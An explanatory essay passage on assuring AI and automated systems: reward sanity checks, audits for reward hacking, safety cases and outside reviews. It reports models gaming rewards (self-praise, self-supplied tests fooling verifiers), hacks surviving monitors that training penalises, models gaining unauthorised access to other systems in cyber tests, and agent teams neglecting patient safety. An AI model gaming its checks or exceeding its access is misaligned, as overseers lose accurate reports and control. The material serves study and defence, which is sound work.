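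Language models may also make the analysis cheaper. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that they draft lists of unsafe commands and their causes for engineers to review. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) regards cost as the main obstacle to wider use of STPA and applies the method to an AI-assisted analysis tool. The hazards it found include a report released with unresolved errors and a system description altered to steer the analysis. Engineers reviewing a model's draft could still overlook an unsafe command or cause that it omitted.

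## Checking a reward before and during training

People can read the requirements from a hazard analysis one at a time, but checking a reward's numbers that way can miss a fault in how they add up, as it did in Booth and colleagues' experiment. Developers therefore also need to test the reward like a program, by calculating the score it gives to behaviour whose merits they already know and checking whether that score makes sense.

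*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for rewards, applies them to 19 publications on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning, and examines ten of those papers in detail. All the checks except the search for loopholes can be done before training.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a good outcome? | At least 13 of 19 papers |
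| Preference order | If everyone agrees that one trip is better than another, does it score higher? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Indifference point | How many crashes will the reward accept in exchange for successful trips? | All 9 accepted far too many |
| Loopholes | Does the trained car behave badly in a way that the reward encourages? | One racing car that hugged the middle of the track |
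| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters, such as passengers' comfort? | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the car behaved? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper state the full reward, time step and stopping rules? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

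*Reward shaping* gives a model hints about how to behave, usually to help it learn faster. One paper's reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail had this guarantee.

The preference check compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. One reward gave a point for every metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashed scored about 501 points and the parked car scored none.

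The check also works on a single term of a reward. Most passengers would much prefer a taxi that cancels half its trips and completes the rest to one that always stops halfway, but rewarding the share of the route completed, which seems reasonable, gives both the same average score.

### The indifference point

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues tested them further by asking how often a car could crash before the reward ranked driving no higher than staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, this *indifference point* is where

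G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, was for getting through a road junction. It deducted 0.01 for every fifth of a second, deducted 10 for a collision, and paid 1 for reaching the other side. A successful turn takes about four seconds and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that stays put until the 20-second limit earns −1. The ratio is therefore

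(−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 1) = 9.1 / 1.8 ≈ 5.1

This reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than about five turns for each crash. The turn is about 20 metres long, so the reward would favour driving even with a crash every 110 metres.

The other reward was the strictest of the nine, but a car could crash about once per kilometre and still score acceptably. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

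By the same formula, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to meet the drunk teenager's standard. With a penalty that large, a car that crashes often early in training could learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a model that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

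The figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length. If staying parked carried no penalty, the junction reward would require about 13 successful turns per crash instead of five, which is still far too few. These were research projects, one set in a racing video game, so the results don't describe the cars that companies deploy. But the calculation takes minutes, and nothing in the ten papers suggests that their authors had done it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers on automated driving still gave too little attention to designing rewards.

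Developers can automate the preference check if they have a record of past judgements. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) scored new rewards for a racing game by how well they agreed with stored preferences between pairs of drives. These scores predicted which trained drivers would be preferred, but they were clearly better than guessing only with about 100 or more preferences. The preferences came from an AI model that looks at images, so a reward that agrees with them might not agree with people's preferences.

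### Changing only what should not matter

The checks so far test for rewards that favor the wrong outcome. A reward can also depend on something it should ignore, such as the private reasoning that Anthropic's reward code accidentally received. To test for that mistake, Redwood Research proposes that engineers take random training episodes, change only the reasoning, and run the reward code again. If the score changes, the reasoning is affecting it.

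Language-model graders may give slightly different scores to identical inputs, so engineers need to measure that variation first. Suppose repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which would hide a real shift of 0.02 in any single pair. Averaging the differences over 400 pairs reduces the random error to about 0.0035, which makes the shift easy to see.

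The same kind of test can show whether flattery or length affects a reward model's scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a sycophantic opening to some answers, good and bad alike, and measured how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher. It also compared average scores for maths answers of different lengths. Several reward models gave long answers lower scores, while the scores from the paper's proposed model hardly varied with length. The length comparison is weaker evidence because it sorted existing answers by length instead of editing them, so the long answers may have been worse.

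A change in score is informative only if the edit preserves the substance of the original. *DynaCF* (2026) edits text using fixed rules instead of letting a language model rewrite it freely. It discards versions that differ too much from the original and requires edited maths and code to keep features such as their numbers.

Engineers also have to think of a feature before they can vary it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searched for such features and found six that may raise scores, including some that make an answer look more complete or professional without improving it. Retraining three reward models on examples built from these features made them less sensitive to superficial cues and largely preserved their general ability to judge answers.

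A grader that ignores its input would pass every test of this kind, so engineers also need to make changes that *should* matter, such as swapping in a wrong answer, and check that the score falls.

### How many samples an audit needs

Some faults only come to light when a person reads what the grader received. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random examples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, which affected about 8% of episodes. If a share f of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples contain none of them is

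(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of cases, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one audit in 4,000. An audit of the same size is much more likely to miss a rarer fault.

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

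Anthropic's smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so an audit of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

The table assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If a reader notices only half of them, a fault in 8% of examples is as hard to find as one in 4%, and about one audit in 60 misses it. Redwood Research adds that somebody would have had to tell the reader that the reasoning was supposed to stay hidden. Otherwise, an example that included it might have looked normal.

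Faults also tend to cluster, because different teams build different training environments. The 8% error affected only three kinds of task. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, and one of them supplies 0.01% of all episodes and always exposes the reasoning. A random sample of 1,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including that environment, but a sample of one episode from each environment would always include it. If only half of that environment's episodes were faulty, sampling five from each environment would give a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty episode.

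Sampling by stage of training helps for the same reason. Anthropic's smaller error was concentrated near the end of training. If a fault affects 1% of episodes in the last hundredth of a run and none before, it affects 0.01% of the whole run. To be likely to catch it, an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 episodes from the whole run, but only about 300 from the last hundredth. Redwood Research also suspects that late episodes have an unusually large influence on the finished model.

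An auditor doesn't know in advance where a fault will be, so some samples should still come from the whole run. Reading is also the slowest part. Software can test 30,000 episodes by changing only the reasoning, but a person would need 500 hours to read them at one minute each.

### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Developers can't close every loophole they know about, so they may want to know how long a model can train before it mostly cheats. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks.

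A model that hacked more before training didn't necessarily reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all changed the timing, which also varied between runs with the same settings. Testing the model only before training is therefore not enough.

Their simulator tracks the chance that the model will answer each problem correctly, hack it, or do something else. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict runs of a model about seven times as large in eight new training set-ups. Its typical error was 11.3%. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict its other runs gave an error of 23.5%, because five runs are a noisy sample.

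The forecasts helped Deng and colleagues find an order of problems that let a model train almost twice as long before hacking took over. The common practice of going from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse. But the simulator learns from runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can't predict when a model will exploit a loophole nobody has noticed.

### Rereading high-scoring outputs

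To find unknown loopholes, auditors can compare a model's highest-scoring answers from different stages of training. If almost every top answer at step 500 contains self-praise and hardly any did at step 50, the reward probably gives higher scores for it, even though the self-praise may look harmless in a single answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could detect reward hacking. They trained a small model on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They kept the original score separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus. It did so in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

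Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a test of medical answers from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

The agent saw the prompts, answers, scores and marking criteria, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common it was, and narrowed down when it began. The best version of the agent estimated when the shortcut began in all six runs. Five estimates were within 16 steps, and the sixth was 82 steps late, in a run where the shortcut spread gradually. Two monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time each missed the shortcut in three of the six runs.

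All six runs contained a planted shortcut, so these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also starts by comparing early answers with late ones, which makes it unclear how soon it could warn a developer during a live run.

The model began exploiting shortcuts earlier when they often occurred in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting favoured words, which were already slightly more common in successful answers, at step 116. It did not begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, until step 478. These results come from only six runs, but they suggest that auditors should watch first for features that usually accompany good work.

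### Stronger checks on some of the answers

A developer may have a verifier that is hard to fool but too expensive to run on every answer. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), the choice of which answers to check determined success or failure.

In the main experiment, a small model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems at every training step. An answer could fool the weak verifier by supplying its own test function, so the strong verifier ran the problem's real tests. At the start of training, which ran for 40 steps, 24% of answers were hacks. The researchers ran the strong verifier on about a third of the answers that passed the weak one, and heavily penalized the hacks it caught.

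| Answers sent to the strong verifier | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers chosen at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers to randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | Near zero |

The last method succeeded in all three runs. It used about half as many strong checks as random selection because there were fewer passing answers to check once hacking declined.

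Catching hacks does the most good on problems where few answers pass, because training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. An answer that passes earns 3.5 and one that fails earns 0.5. If only one of 16 answers passes, its reward is 2.8 above the average, but if 12 pass, each is only 0.75 above it. Training therefore reinforces a successful hack most when few other answers pass.

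The size of the penalty mattered too. Suppose every passing answer to a problem is a hack, and the strong verifier lowers them all to 0.5, the reward for an ordinary failure. All 16 answers then have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them, while hacks that nobody checked still receive 3.5. In one run with this milder correction, 46% of answers were still hacks at the end, even though the auditors checked the problems with the fewest passes. Lowering caught hacks to −2.5, as far below an ordinary failure as unchecked hacks are above it, removed nearly all the hacking.

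The method failed when the researchers checked only 10% of passing answers. At the end of two such runs, 40% and 45% of answers were still hacks, compared with less than 0.3% when they checked 20%.

Li and colleagues found the same contrast between targeted and random checks in a second environment with arithmetic puzzles. Two methods that compensate statistically for checking only a sample also reduced hacking there, but left the model 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new puzzles. In all these experiments, the researchers used small models and short runs, and assumed the strong verifier was always right.

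### Measures kept out of the reward

Developers can also track a measure that they do not use in training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

The measure needs enough examples to be reliable. Verma reports that the ranking of results changed when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. For a model that is right half the time, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and about 4 with 500.

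A measure that is not part of the reward can still have the same weakness as the reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model to praise itself, and it followed instructions much less well than the model trained without a bonus (23.7 against 33.3). Yet it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5), a general test graded by another language model. The researchers suspect that the tricks that raised the model's reward also raised its score from this grader.

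A team that wants to know whether a model is hacking has to measure hacking as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can miss it. In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, about half of the answers to new problems were hacks after random audits and almost none were after targeted audits, but accuracy on those problems was about the same.

When such a measure exposes a bad reward, developers have to fix the reward without introducing a new fault. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a way to test the change first. In the paper, a language-model judge supplied the reward for training a model to build web forms, and it gave high scores to some forms whose controls didn't work. An AI auditor compared the judge's scores with whether a simulated user could complete the task, proposed new marking rules, and applied them to stored forms before training resumed. Since the forms stayed the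 same, any change in score came from the new rules. But stored forms reflect only the old model's ways of exploiting the reward, so a model trained on the new rules may find others.

### Testing written principles

Developers also train models on written principles of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These principles can conflict, as Waymo's two rules about buses did. Suppose one principle requires an assistant to respect adults' choices and another requires it to protect users from harm. If someone asks for help planning a ten-day fast, the principles may require opposite answers, or may not settle how much help is acceptable. The people and programs that score the model's answers then have to decide, and may do so inconsistently.

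*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested specifications with more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and compared the answers of twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. In the specifications, the study found principles that contradicted each other, wording open to several readings, and guidance too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

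Auditors can use disagreement to choose which answers to read. If 1% of answers in ordinary scenarios violated the principles, a reviewer would find about one violation in 100 answers. In scenarios with disagreement, at 5 to 13 times that rate, the reviewer would find about 5 to 13.

Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, which wouldn't be a defect in either company's principles. However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the tests also exposed problems among models trained on the same specification, where that explanation doesn't apply. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if every model flatters users, they will all give the same answer and the comparison won't detect the flattery.

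### Intent and the independence of audits

Every check here requires some idea of what the designers intended. Knox and colleagues could use a crash as a test case because nobody prefers crashing to staying parked, but people disagree about how much delay is worth a smoother ride. An auditor who finds that a reward gives higher scores to short answers has to decide whether the designers wanted short answers.

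An auditor can learn what a reward favours without knowing what its makers intended. Yan and Hewitt gave a language model samples of high-reward and low-reward outputs from throughout a training run and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model to score well. When they included it in the prompts during training, the models began to mention the real reward in their reasoning, with statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". A monitor's ability to recognise hacking rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A person still has to compare the description with what the makers want.

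Using an audit's results as a training signal can make the audit less reliable. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of every 100 hacks, and training penalises the ones it catches. Training may then remove those 95 and leave the five that the monitor misses. The monitor would then report no hacking, and the remaining hacks could become more common unnoticed. Redwood Research warns of this effect, and Google saw something similar when a penalty affected its model's written reasoning.

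Li and colleagues trained against their audit, and this worked because the real tests were much harder to fool than the simpler ones. They warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the model towards exploiting them. Repairing the reward that caused a hack carries less of this risk than penalising whatever a monitor flags, though the model may still find another loophole. In either case, developers need at least one check that affects neither training nor their choice of which version to keep, because repeatedly picking the version that scores best on a check also selects for versions that exploit its blind spots.

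## Who approves, on what evidence, and when approval ends

Hazard analyses and audits produce evidence, but somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to put the system into use. A complete approval has five parts: a person who decides, a person who can stop the system, a list of what the developers must show, the conditions under which the system may run, and the events that cancel the approval.

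The company's head of operations might decide whether to approve the delivery robots, while a safety engineer could halt them at any time. The developers would have to show that a robot stops before it touches someone who steps in front of it. The approval might cover two robots in one town during daylight, and end when the company wants to add a third robot.

Some of the approvals described earlier lacked one of these parts. OpenAI overruled the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o, and nothing cancelled Boeing's safety assessment when the company raised MCAS's limit.

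It makes sense to separate the power to approve a deployment from the power to stop it. The head of operations, who approves it, has to weigh the risk against the benefits, including revenue. The safety engineer needs only a serious doubt to stop it, because an unnecessary halt usually causes just a short delay.

### The safety case

Developers often present a safety case, which contains a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step. A good one also records the doubts, which safety engineers call *defeaters*.

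Suppose the robot company claims that its robots are safe enough to use the town's pavements by day. It argues that they always give way to people, and its evidence is 500 test trips without a collision. One defeater would be that all 500 trips took place during the school holidays. The company could repeat the trips in term time, limit the approval to the holidays, or accept the remaining risk and explain why.

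*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters that remain open in a worked example of a safety case for an advanced AI model. One is that the model might use strategies no human would, so a comparison with human abilities could understate the risk. Another is that two of the claims depend on the same kind of proxy test. An open defeater shows the person who decides where the argument is weakest, but it doesn't mean the case will fail.

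### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a 281-page standard for driverless vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it deals with the quality of the company's safety argument and is not a test of the vehicle. The standard requires companies to keep a log of hazards and provides lists of topics for the safety case to cover. GlobalSpec quotes a clause stating that these lists are not exhaustive and that the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

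UL says the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could therefore both conform to it while running cars with very different crash rates.

ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the company. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor mostly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its support. Experts on the development team do the substantive technical assessment.

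Under that division of work, an auditor could trace Boeing's four-second assumption to its source without asking whether it was true of ordinary pilots.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A company usually writes a safety case because it wants to release something, so its writers know from the start what they are supposed to conclude. This can easily lead to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks and picks test tasks that are unlikely to reveal that ability.

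The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry after one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict on the safety case: "It missed the key dangers. It was essentially a 'paperwork' exercise."

Critics disagree about how much to conclude from such failures. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to write. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) goes further, stating that some industries that rely on safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, challenged that statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if the rates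 are higher, offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison between industries can't isolate the effect of safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a risk in safety cases, but note that most other safety activities have not been shown to be worth their cost either. The same bias can affect any report a company writes on its own product, because the company has reasons to reach a favourable conclusion.

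### Remedies for a one-sided case

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers search for defeaters systematically and record how they dealt with each one. It also recommends a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is not safe. Competent outside reviewers are also a good defence, but they typically arrive near the end, when changes are expensive.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a trial of these ideas. Google DeepMind had published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want. The argument has two premises:

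1. To cause such harm, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Most of DeepMind's testing addressed the second. Six outside reviewers, who set out to show that the model was not safe, also challenged the first. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That failure required no stealth, only access to a powerful update system whose ordinary controls failed. A misaligned model with similar access might need to get only one harmful change accepted.

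The reviewers' other main example is weaker. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, but that is below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe financial harm.

They also found that DeepMind hadn't defined the conditions of use. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

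On the second premise, the reviewers asked whether each test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

The trial shows that outsiders can find substantial gaps with little help from the developer, but not that their review made anything safer. People looking for faults in a long argument will nearly always find some. The reviewers advise that each reviewer list the ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, to avoid repeating the developer's omissions. This would take little effort.

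### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. In October 2026, three of its staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

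Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of a safety case. The misalignment section makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes.

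The METR reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

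The reason for their agreement matters as much as the agreement. If safeguards keep a risk low, the conclusion may still hold for the next model. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the conclusion gets weaker with every improvement, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

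In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests.

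### More access and less to publish

Shortly before the October review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

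The first results of the new arrangement require readers to take much of the reasoning on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more than before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

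In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of reliance on private judgement. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Financial auditors can work in private because everyone knows the rules of accounting, but researchers who are still working out the rules need to see each other's evidence.

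Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that an internal search missed. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

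### Diffusion of responsibility

A reviewer's doubt is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. It plausibly contributed to several earlier cases, such as the lost spacecraft where nobody was in charge of the whole mission.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000.

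The agents had to choose between patients' safety and the budget because no program could satisfy both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them while treating nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

Teams caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two other recent models, and only 1 and 5 for the two least capable. The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team across the five models. The last column estimates how much of that improvement came from three behaviours: testing the whole program, noticing that it harmed patients, and trying to fix it.

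| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programming agents, which the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, specified what the whole program had to achieve. The document didn't make agents test more, but Srinivasan and colleagues think it made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

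Only the combination worked reliably. The lead alone had uneven results on two of the five models, and the document alone helped only a little, and inconsistently. The group chat's average benefit was uncertain enough that it could be zero.

Other arrangements did not close the gap, including having other agents review the work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Each of the eight programmers had one part to finish, and apparently one of them needed to have the whole program as its job.

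In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is. The three behaviours also explained less of the gap in this task.

The evidence for this explanation has limits. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to the result of each run, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All the agents were versions of Claude. The study also isn't evidence about human teams. Agents follow the limits of an assigned task closely because developers train them to, whereas people may hold back out of embarrassment or fear for their jobs.

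Still, the arrangement that worked is easy to copy. An approval can name one person who is responsible for the safety of the whole system and has the authority to change it. The person needs that authority because otherwise the role mainly serves to assign blame after a failure.

### What should reopen an approval

An approval covers a system as it was when reviewed, in the conditions its developers described. The MIT Energy Initiative lists missing or ignored procedures for managing change among the problems behind accidents in dangerous industries. Four kinds of change deserve a new review.

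| Trigger | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The system gets more authority | A coding agent that could only read a live database can now delete from it | How bad each mistake could be, and whether anyone could undo it |
| It moves to a new place or group of users | A chatbot for office workers becomes available to schoolchildren | Every assumption about the surroundings and the users |
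| A supervisor's role changes | Uber takes the second operator out of its test cars | Which mistakes the supervisor used to catch, and who will catch them now |
| A fix fails | Waymo's cars pass school buses after the correction | Whether the first diagnosis was right, and whether to restrict use until somebody knows |

If engineers have recorded which assumptions support which claims, they can limit the review to the claims that a change affects. Reviewers would soon start approving without reading if a company repeated its whole approval after every small edit.

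New information can be a reason to revisit an approval even when the system hasn't changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes how Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic then revised its earlier risk assessment, which had depended on that safeguard throughout the gap.

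Someone also has to judge whether a trigger has occurred, and the developer has an interest in finding that it hasn't. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Vague thresholds make such disagreements likely, so it helps to decide in advance which measurement to use and who will interpret it.

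An expiry date is useful when nobody notices a change that should have triggered a review. If permission ends after six months, the developer has to come back with current evidence, whereas open-ended permission lets the system keep running until somebody cancels it. The right period depends on how fast the system changes. DeepMind assumed that models developed between its regular tests would stay below a danger threshold if the last tested model was well short of it. The reviewers of its safety case objected that developers are deliberately improving some of the relevant abilities because those abilities make a model more useful.

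### Staged release or review before release

A developer can look for defects before anyone uses the system, or do a *staged release*, giving it to a few people first and expanding if nothing goes wrong.

| | Review before release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reviewers' time: about four person-months for one round on DeepMind's case | Monitoring, running two versions, and repairing any harm |
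| Delay | Everyone waits | The first users get the system at once and the rest wait |
| Who bears the risk of a missed defect | All users, as soon as the system is released | The first users and the people around them |
| What it finds best | Defects that a reader or tester can imagine | Common defects with visible effects |

How much a release stage reveals depends on its size. Suppose a service will have a million uses a day, and a defect harms one user in every 10,000 uses. A full release would harm about 100 people a day. If the developer first released the service to 1% of users for a week, the defect would harm about seven people, and the chance that it would harm nobody and stay hidden is less than one in 1,000.

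A week without incidents at the 1% stage is weak evidence that rare harm is absent. If the defect harms only one user in a million, that week has about a 7% chance of producing even one case. The developer would need to stay at 1% for 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one, while a full release would harm about one person a day.

For a staged release to work, somebody also has to recognise the harm when it happens. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o was a small staged release, but its results were misleading because users liked the flattery.

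The people who bear the risk of a stage of deployment often haven't agreed to it. A company can ask for volunteers to try a chatbot, but a driverless car's first stage also exposes every pedestrian in the town to risk. Review before release puts more of the burden on the developer, who pays for the review and earns nothing from the system in the meantime, but it also delays the system for people who would have benefited from it.

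Staged release suits harm that the developer can notice quickly and undo, but it is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe, because even one is too many. For advanced AI models, a review timed for the public release may also come too late, because the company starts using the model internally before then. Anthropic's report rates catastrophic harm from outside use as less likely than harm from internal use, and it describes a review before internal use begins.

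The two approaches work best in sequence. Reviewers can't anticipate everything, and METR's agreement in May depended partly on evidence that didn't exist when the model came out. A review can rule out irreversible harms and set the size of the first stage. Each expansion then needs a new approval, with its own evidence and a named person who can refuse it.
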